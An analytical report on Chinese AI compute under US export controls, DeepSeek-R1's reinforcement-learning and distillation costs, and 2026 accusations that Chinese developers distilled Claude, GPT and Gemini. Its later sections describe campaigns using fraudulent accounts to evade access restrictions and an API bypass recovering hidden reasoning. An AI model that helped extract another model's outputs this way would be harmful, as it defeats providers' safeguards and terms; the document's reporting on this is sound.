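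The same 758 chips can also do a lot of inference. Suppose reading memory limits them to 10% of their peak speed. Running the Qwen model, which uses 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, they would still produce about 100 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 10 million answers of 10,000 tokens, or about 2,000 attempts with the 50-million-token budget that AISI used in its hacking tests. It would be ample for a company's internal work or for a group with a few hard questions, but not for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

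Inference is also easier to fit within the rule because it can be split across separate sites. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and send each user request to any one of them. To use all 7,000 in a single pre-training run, it would have to connect the sites, which would then probably count as linked. The rule's wording doesn't distinguish training from inference, but it will probably restrict large training runs more. This doesn't apply to all training, because a developer can also spread the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning over several sites.

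According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by moving training into China and running inference overseas. They would then use overseas compute mainly for inference, and would have less of it than before. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared.

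### What China has

Estimates of China's supply have to include imported, smuggled and domestic chips as well as rented capacity, all of which are hard to count. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips totalling more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If that estimate is even roughly right, the controls have failed to stop a large volume of chips.

The best-documented domestic site is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which draws on satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment, estimates that the site grew from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. It projects 141,000 for early 2028. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of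 an H100. The site uses 170 megawatts for computing, about a ninth of SemiAnalysis's power figure, though the two estimates may measure power differently.

Horinger alone has more than 100 times the compute that a Chinese company can rent at one foreign site without a licence. At 40% of peak speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, or 72 days at 20%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that Huawei gives the whole site to one developer and gets tens of thousands of its chips to work together reliably. Still, it suggests that China as a country has enough compute for some very large training runs. The shortage limits how many it can do, how many developers can do them, and how much compute is left for experiments and customers.

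Poor software makes Chinese chips less useful than their peak speed suggests. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Inference is less demanding because a model can run on a few chips and a failure affects only some requests. Hugging Face reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training runs. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) set out to check this and other claims against engineering estimates.

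Even if Chinese chips suit inference better than training, China is not on course to have enough of them to become rich in inference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it calls very aggressive assumptions. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster and its chips are improving faster. The paper argues for keeping the controls, but Epoch AI is even more pessimistic about Huawei, estimating that its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese-made memory.

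The figure is low mainly because Huawei lacks enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. The United States has restricted exports of HBM to China since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a gap of about 100 times, so Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei obtained ten times its domestic supply of HBM through smuggling, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. The shortage is directly relevant to inference, which needs memory bandwidth. Bandwidth was the one thing the H20 had in abundance, and it depends on HBM, the component that China finds hardest to make.

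Reports from the Chinese market also describe a shortage of inference. Liang (2026), *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the shortage of advanced capacity in July 2026 to rising token consumption as companies adopt language models and agents. At the same time, part of the country's lower- and mid-tier capacity was underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. Better software could make some of those idle chips useful for inference, but for now the chips do not help a company that needs fast answers from a large model.

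The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* that a leading American AI company has about ten times the compute of a leading Chinese one. Even so, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

That lag could grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to increase from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. If each release needs a fixed amount of compute, Moonshot currently gets at least half of its development compute from abroad. The forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the November rule does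 not impose, and people close to the company may have reasons to make the rule sound harmful. Still, it is the most concrete sign so far that renting overseas compute mattered a lot for training new models, not only for serving customers.

### How well "inference-rich" fits

"Inference-rich" is mostly the wrong description of China's large developers. They have fewer advanced chips for every purpose, so they are badly placed to make up for a shortage of training compute with inference, or the reverse. Suppose a Chinese company has a tenth of an American rival's compute for both pre-training and inference. By the rule of thumb from Ord's earlier analysis, it would need about 27 times as much inference per answer to make up for the difference in pre-training, so it could produce only about one answer for every 270 of its rival's. The rule of thumb is rough, but under any plausible version of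 it, this would be a poor way to run a popular service.

The label fits smaller users much better. They can fine-tune an open-weight model, or run one on a few thousand difficult tasks, using rented chips below the threshold, imported H20s or perhaps idle domestic chips. For these users, the controls make only pre-training compute scarce.

A shortage of inference may give the large developers another reason to distil, because a small student model lets them serve more customers with the same chips. Distillation would then be partly a response to scarcity, but of inference rather than training compute. This is also consistent with the rival view, since lower running costs are worth having with or without export controls.

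The deadline of 17 February 2027 may help distinguish between the two readings. Chinese developers differ in how much they rely on foreign data centres, so some will lose far more compute under the rule than others. But the comparison will be hard to interpret because American companies have been tightening their defences against distillation at the same time. The Business Times attributes the delay of Z.AI's next flagship model partly to those defences.

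## DeepSeek-R1 and the small models trained on its answers

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and six smaller models trained mostly on answers from an earlier version of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first described these models. A peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September, and its supplementary material gave the cost for the first time. The published details are enough to estimate how much of the work was inference, and how little compute it takes to train a smaller model once the larger one exists.

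### From V3 to R1

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The run took just under two months on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023.

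DeepSeek then tried reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. The training repeated five steps:

1. DeepSeek picks questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
2. The current model writes 16 answers to each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 in the last fifth of the run).
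3. A program scores each answer on whether it is correct and follows the required format.
4. The training software compares each score with the other scores for the same question. An answer with score r gets an "advantage" of A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 answers.
5. The software changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The updated model then writes the next answers.

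Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as much compute. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

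DeepSeek updated the model 10,400 times, each time using 512 of the model's own answers, 16 for each of 32 questions. In total, the model learned from about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate most of a set of about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on that set, so R1 was trained partly on the output of its own earlier version. DeepSeek then ran another 1,700 updates of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam.

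### Why reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Generating the answers takes about a quarter of the arithmetic by the 2N and 6ND rules (2 of every 8 FLOP), but a much larger share of the time, because the chip has to reread the weights for every token it writes. During the update, it can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. Chips also sit idle waiting for the longest answers to finish.

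Several papers have measured how the time is divided, including *History Rhymes* (2025), *RollPacker* (2025) and *SortedRL* (2026). The newest figures come from *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey with several co-authors from Huawei.

| Source | Training task | Share taken by generation |
|---|---|---|
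| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Programming, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *RollPacker* | Answers that another model scores | 71% |
| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Requests from a live service, with long reasoning | 58% |
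| Gholipour and colleagues | Requests from a live service | 49% |

The share depends heavily on answer length, and Gholipour and colleagues attribute their lower figures to shorter answers. Reasoning models write long answers, so the higher figures are probably closer to the share for R1.

DeepSeek's own costs fit this pattern. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 5,000 tokens, which is an assumption, its reinforcement learning took:

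- Tokens: 5.3 million × 5,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^10
- Compute: 8 × 37 billion × 2.7 × 10^10 ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 0.24% of V3's pre-training compute. But the share is 3.8% when measured in chip hours, since DeepSeek reports 101,000 for R1-Zero and 2,664,000 for V3's pre-training. A chip hour of reinforcement learning therefore did about a sixteenth as much arithmetic as a chip hour of pre-training, or an eighth if the answers were twice as long as assumed. In an early estimate, Epoch AI put the reinforcement learning at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but it assumed 65,536 answers per update, 128 times the number DeepSeek later disclosed.

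*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a developer gains by generating answers on H20 chips, which have fast memory, and updating the weights on H800s. At rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens per dollar as the H800, while the H800 processed 3.12 times as many per dollar when updating the weights. Per chip, an H20 was therefore about 95% as fast as an H800 at generating answers but only about a ninth as fast at updating the weights. Using 24 H800s and 24 H20s together finished the training at least 1.49 times as fast as a similarly priced set of only H800s or only H20s.

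A developer with many inference chips and few training chips can therefore use the inference chips to improve a model's weights. A country or company that seems short of training compute but rich in inference has more training compute than it seems to, because it can also use much of its inference capacity for training. A developer that already had a strong base model could still do this under a rule that restricted only the chips best suited to pre-training.

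The split has technical limits. Yan and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than V3. DeepSeek's models also use a form of attention that saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that arithmetic, not memory, limits them when the text is long, which would make the H20's advantage smaller. Gholipour and colleagues add that the software that generates answers must assign almost the same probabilities to tokens as the software that updates the weights, or the differences distort the training. Using two kinds of chip probably makes it harder to keep the probabilities close.

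### How DeepSeek trained the students

DeepSeek also trained the smaller models on the 800,000 examples it had made for R1. About 600,000 were reasoning problems. The model from R1's first round of reinforcement learning had written several answers to each, and DeepSeek had kept only the correct, readable ones. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came largely from V3's fine-tuning data. Strictly speaking, the teachers were V3 and an unfinished R1 that had not yet had its final training in harmlessness, though DeepSeek describes the whole set as R1's output.

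DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on this set, going through it two or three times. Each example included the teacher's full chain of reasoning as well as its final answer. DeepSeek did not also train the students with reinforcement learning, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model directly with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 updates, to find out whether the teacher was necessary. The results below are percentages of problems solved. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems.

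| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

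At 32 billion parameters, distillation beat direct reinforcement learning on every benchmark, and by 25.6 percentage points on AIME. That is a gap of only about eight problems, because the exam has 30, but DeepSeek averaged each score over 64 attempts and the gap is too wide to be chance alone. Direct reinforcement learning was also a fair effort for its time, since its model roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0% on AIME.

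The comparison still doesn't isolate the method, because the two models were trained on different sets of questions and DeepSeek tried only one recipe for the direct run. Model size also matters. DeepSeek says that reinforcement learning gave no meaningful improvement on AIME in its early trials with a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model, whose answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, so direct reinforcement learning can work in a small model, at least when the base model is already strong in the subject.

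### What a student costs

The compute for the 32-billion-parameter student follows from the same rules of thumb, assuming 5,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data:

- Data: 800,000 × 5,000 = 4 × 10^9 tokens
- Generating the data: 2 × 37 billion × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × 32 billion × 8 × 10^9 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

These are low estimates. The examples actually averaged 5,355 tokens, and with three passes the student's training would have taken about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The figure for generation leaves out the answers DeepSeek threw away, as well as attention, which Epoch AI thinks roughly doubles the compute V3 needs at this length. If DeepSeek kept one answer in four, generation took four times as much compute. Even so, training the student took at most about a thousandth of V3's pre-training compute. A Chinese company can rent 758 H100s at one foreign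 site without triggering the American licence requirement, and they could do this training in about an hour and a half.

Estimated the same way, the direct reinforcement learning took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, more than four times as much as training the student, and the result was worse. The gap in chip time was probably wider, because much of reinforcement learning is spent generating text, which is slow.

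Distillation also uses more chip time to generate the data than to train the student. At 40% of an H800's peak speed, training the student would take about 1,000 chip hours, or $2,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes. DeepSeek reports spending 5,000 chip hours, or $10,000, on creating its fine-tuning data. However, it used that data for all six students and R1 itself, so each additional student required only its own training.

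A developer without R1's weights could have bought the answers. Epoch AI gives R1's price at release as $2.20 per million output tokens, so the training set's 4.3 billion tokens would have cost about $9,500. At OpenAI's price for o1, $60 per million, they would have cost about $260,000. OpenAI did not show customers o1's full reasoning, and Epoch AI suggests that a company would keep such reasoning secret because fine-tuning on a limited number of reasoning examples is successful.

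All these figures start from a finished teacher. DeepSeek published the following costs for making it:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
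| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to $294,000, the widely reported price of R1. That sum excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Scarce training compute would delay pre-training much more than the later work. On 758 H800s, which have the same total processing performance as H100s, V3's pre-training would take nearly five months and the work from R1-Zero to R1 about eight days.

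The published costs leave out earlier research. The figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes prior experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. SemiAnalysis is confident that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, but those chips served many projects, so the total is not the price of any one model. DeepSeek was not unusual in using compute for research beyond the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which includes the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, attributes less than half of developers' research and development compute to the runs that produce released models.

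Someone who distils R1 avoids most of this research as well as the final runs. They benefit from the method that worked without repeating DeepSeek's experiments with two that it abandoned: a model that scored each step of the reasoning, and a tree search like the one in AlphaGo.

### What the students did not gain

The students' gains were mostly in mathematics. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on science questions and programming. The 32-billion-parameter student was 7 points behind R1 on AIME but more than 9 behind on science questions. This roughly fits the training data, in which mathematics and programming made up about 92% of the tokens. DeepSeek published the students' scores only on reasoning benchmarks, so its results are weak evidence of their general knowledge or writing ability.

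Some of the gain also comes from using more compute at inference. On a set of competition problems, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens per answer, while R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning. The small models learned to reason at length like R1. Distillation here mostly taught them to make use of a larger inference budget, so part of the money a developer saves on training goes to running the model instead.

The student's base model matters too. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, although both learned from the same examples. Qwen's developers had already used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train its base model, slightly more than V3 took. Fine-tuning on a few billion tokens can teach a model to use the abilities it gained from pre-training on trillions of tokens, but it cannot replace that pre-training.

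Distillation requires a teacher model that is better than the student at the task. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A cap on everyone's training compute would eventually limit students too, because no better teachers would appear. If the cap applied only to some developers, the others' models could still serve as teachers.

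R1 supports the view that developers distil because it takes little compute. DeepSeek had pre-trained its own teacher model despite the American chip controls, and it says it made the small models to give more people access to capable models that use less energy. There is a separate dispute over whether DeepSeek also learned from American models. It says that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not add any on purpose.

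### On-policy distillation

DeepSeek's students learned from text that a teacher had written. When a student works alone, it has to continue from its own text, and one early mistake can put it in a position that none of the teacher's answers covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers and the teacher grade them, token by token. Training then reduces the average, over the tokens the student wrote, of:

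log(student's probability for the token) − log(teacher's probability for the token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, their log probabilities differ by log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token. This method gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer. That helps explain why distillation, partly by this method, took so much less compute than reinforcement learning for Alibaba's small Qwen3 models.

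By 2026 developers were using the method to train large models as well as small ones. NVIDIA names it in the title of its report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, which *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers. Xiaomi used it to combine several specialised teachers in one student, MiMo-V2-Flash; *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites that model's report alongside Qwen3's. The method still has problems. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* also cites work on answers that grow too long during training and on keeping training stable, and *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a study of the "warm-up" training that students get beforehand.

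In DeepSeek's original distillation method, the teacher generates all the training text, which a student's developer can buy. In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student generates new answers throughout its training, so its developer has to supply the compute for that inference. For a 32-billion-parameter student and a teacher of V3's size, each token takes about 64 billion FLOP for the student to generate, 74 billion for the teacher to grade and 192 billion for the student to learn from. As in reinforcement learning, generation requires the least arithmetic but can easily take the most time.

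The newer method also requires more access to the teacher. The standard version needs the teacher's probability for each token the student generated. A developer can get these probabilities from its own model or an open-weight one, but usually not from a competitor's API. Researchers are working on versions that need only the teacher's text. Until those work as well, the most efficient form of distillation will favour developers that own a strong model or can download one, and open weights will be more useful than API access for training a student.

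Developers normally discard the millions of answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning and keep only the final weights, but those answers may be more useful than they have assumed. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the answers as a second record of what the model learned. If they can replace the original training, as the title implies, a developer that obtained them could gain much of the benefit of reinforcement learning for the price of fine-tuning, without generating any answers itself.

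## The distillation campaigns against American models

DeepSeek trained R1's small student models on answers from its own models. In 2026 American AI companies and security agencies accused DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers of also training on answers from American models, against the owners' terms of use. Chinese researchers describe smaller projects of this kind in their papers. The dispute is therefore mostly about how large the campaigns are, how much they have improved Chinese models, and why developers run them.

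Distillation itself is legal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, describes it as authorised when it happens within one company or when an open model's licence permits it. Neither condition holds when a Chinese developer distils Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude's weights are private, and Anthropic does not sell access to it in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

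### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added four more companies: Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI outside China. The two reports give these minimum numbers of exchanges:

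| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.AI | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
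| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

Many of these exchanges did not produce a new training example. Anthropic says that Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already extracted, and that Alibaba also had Claude help build its research software. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the results for training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests, some containing confidential data.

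Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a reporter's questions about the September figures.

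Other American companies have reported similar campaigns in less detail. Google counted over 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in early July 2026, to extract model reasoning that the company hides from users. OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gave no hard evidence. The main support from outside the companies is a paper in which eight researchers from seven institutions showed that hidden reasoning could be recovered through an API. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that their findings suggest Moonshot may have done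 so and also implicate a Z.AI model.

The American government has gone further than the companies. In April a White House memo alleged "coordinated campaigns" that used tens of thousands of accounts, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knows about the campaigns.

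They infer that distillation is the core from the sophistication of the campaigns and their scale, which they put at billions of tokens. That is plenty for fine-tuning, since the set DeepSeek used for R1 had 4.3 billion tokens. Pre-training takes far more, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. The figure could support the claim that distillation is central to the later stages of training, but it is weak evidence about the rest of training.

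Some details in the advisory are puzzling. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August 2025 or later, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the agencies do not say so. The list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with a permissive licence, so distilling it would count as authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

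### What Chinese documents and officials say

Reuters looked for evidence of distillation in more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne carried the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

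These documents show that the practice is common and that researchers saw no need to hide it. But the projects are tiny compared with the alleged campaigns, so they do not confirm Anthropic's numbers. AsiaOne also reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said distillation was a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, including American companies that have distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. An American official told Reuters that at a meeting in Chengdu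 in July, they defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

Some critics in the United States find the complaints hypocritical, because American developers trained their own models on text they took from the internet, often without permission. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* responds that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get around explicit restrictions, and that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts. That response is reasonable about the fake accounts, but it does not show that training on another model's outputs is wrong in itself.

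### How much distillation contributes

The American official who described the Chengdu meeting said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Independent estimates are closer to the second view. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, based on a few imperfect comparisons. For models distilled from R1, the apparent saving in pre-training was several-fold on science questions but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark, which suggests that single benchmarks are misleading. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of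 its training method. If distillation makes compute go three times as far, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute is still behind by a factor of more than three.

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects estimated that the exchanges in the February report came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all from MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges. That is a lot for fine-tuning, given that Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set had 20 billion. Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies, partly because training on a particular teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but that judgement is out of date if DeepSeek really had 80 times as many in two weeks of July.

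Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it gives no figures. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the benefit of any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

Student models can also do better than simple copying would allow. The White House memo said that models from these campaigns do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true by April, citing the hacking abilities of Z.AI's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. If Lebovic is right, Z.AI must have added something of its own.

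### Compute, cost and speed

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because an American model can answer a difficult question once, and the Chinese team can keep the answer and train on it repeatedly. This account supports the view that scarcity drives distillation, but it does not specify which kind of compute the developer saves.

Alibaba's campaign is large enough for a rough calculation. Suppose that its exchanges averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumed for the earlier campaigns, and that Claude uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a number that Anthropic has not disclosed:

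- Tokens: 151 million × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 1.5 to 3.8 trillion
- Compute to generate them: 2 × 100 billion × 1.5 to 3.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^23 to 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP
- Time on 758 H100s at 10% of peak speed: about 7 to 17 weeks

Alibaba could have generated a similar amount of text from an open-weight model in roughly the time the campaign took, even with only the 758 chips that the November rule allows at one foreign site without a license. Saving inference compute is therefore unlikely to have been its main motive. To generate answers as good as Claude's, Alibaba would first have needed to train a model as good as Claude.

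The companies behind these campaigns seem to have wanted to develop models faster as well as to save money on training and research. The NSA, CISA and FBI give both motives, saying that distillation shortens development and lowers its cost. MiniMax also moved faster than it would have needed to if it only wanted cheap text. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

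Every developer behind the leaders has these motives, whether or not it faces an embargo. Thinking Machines, an American company, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Like xAI, the company learned from a competitor's model even though no export rule limited its access to chips.

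Alibaba's place at the top of the table also weakens the argument from Interconnected that Chinese developers distil because they lack data. Alibaba has plenty of data from its other businesses, yet over the same three months Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to it as to Moonshot. This weakens the compute explanation too, since Alibaba probably has more chips than the independent developers. But Alibaba is also a much larger company, and Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects.

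### What happened when access became harder

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, which created a rough natural experiment. If distillation matters little, Chinese developers should have carried on much as before.

Stronger defences against distillation apparently slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the defences had partly held it up, and that the new chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The Business Times reports that Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it made from an existing model with 750 billion parameters. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the defences had slowed its work and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google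 and Meta models for distillation*).

Each of these accounts depends on one anonymous source. GLM-5.5 also has four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4, so it would probably have been slow to train in any case. With those reservations, the delays count against the prediction in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that losing access would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. They also fit badly with the agencies' view of distillation as the core of the whole strategy, because Z.AI still released a model that month. Z.AI says that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. It may be exaggerating, or may have used answers it collected before the defences improved, but neither would mean that it depends on distillation alone.

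GLM-5.4 also seems to fit the scarcity argument that a developer who cannot finish a new model will adapt an old one. But the reported obstacle was a shortage of teacher models' answers as well as chips. The crackdown changed developers' access to teacher models but not their own compute, so it can show that distillation is useful to them but not that scarce compute led them to use it.

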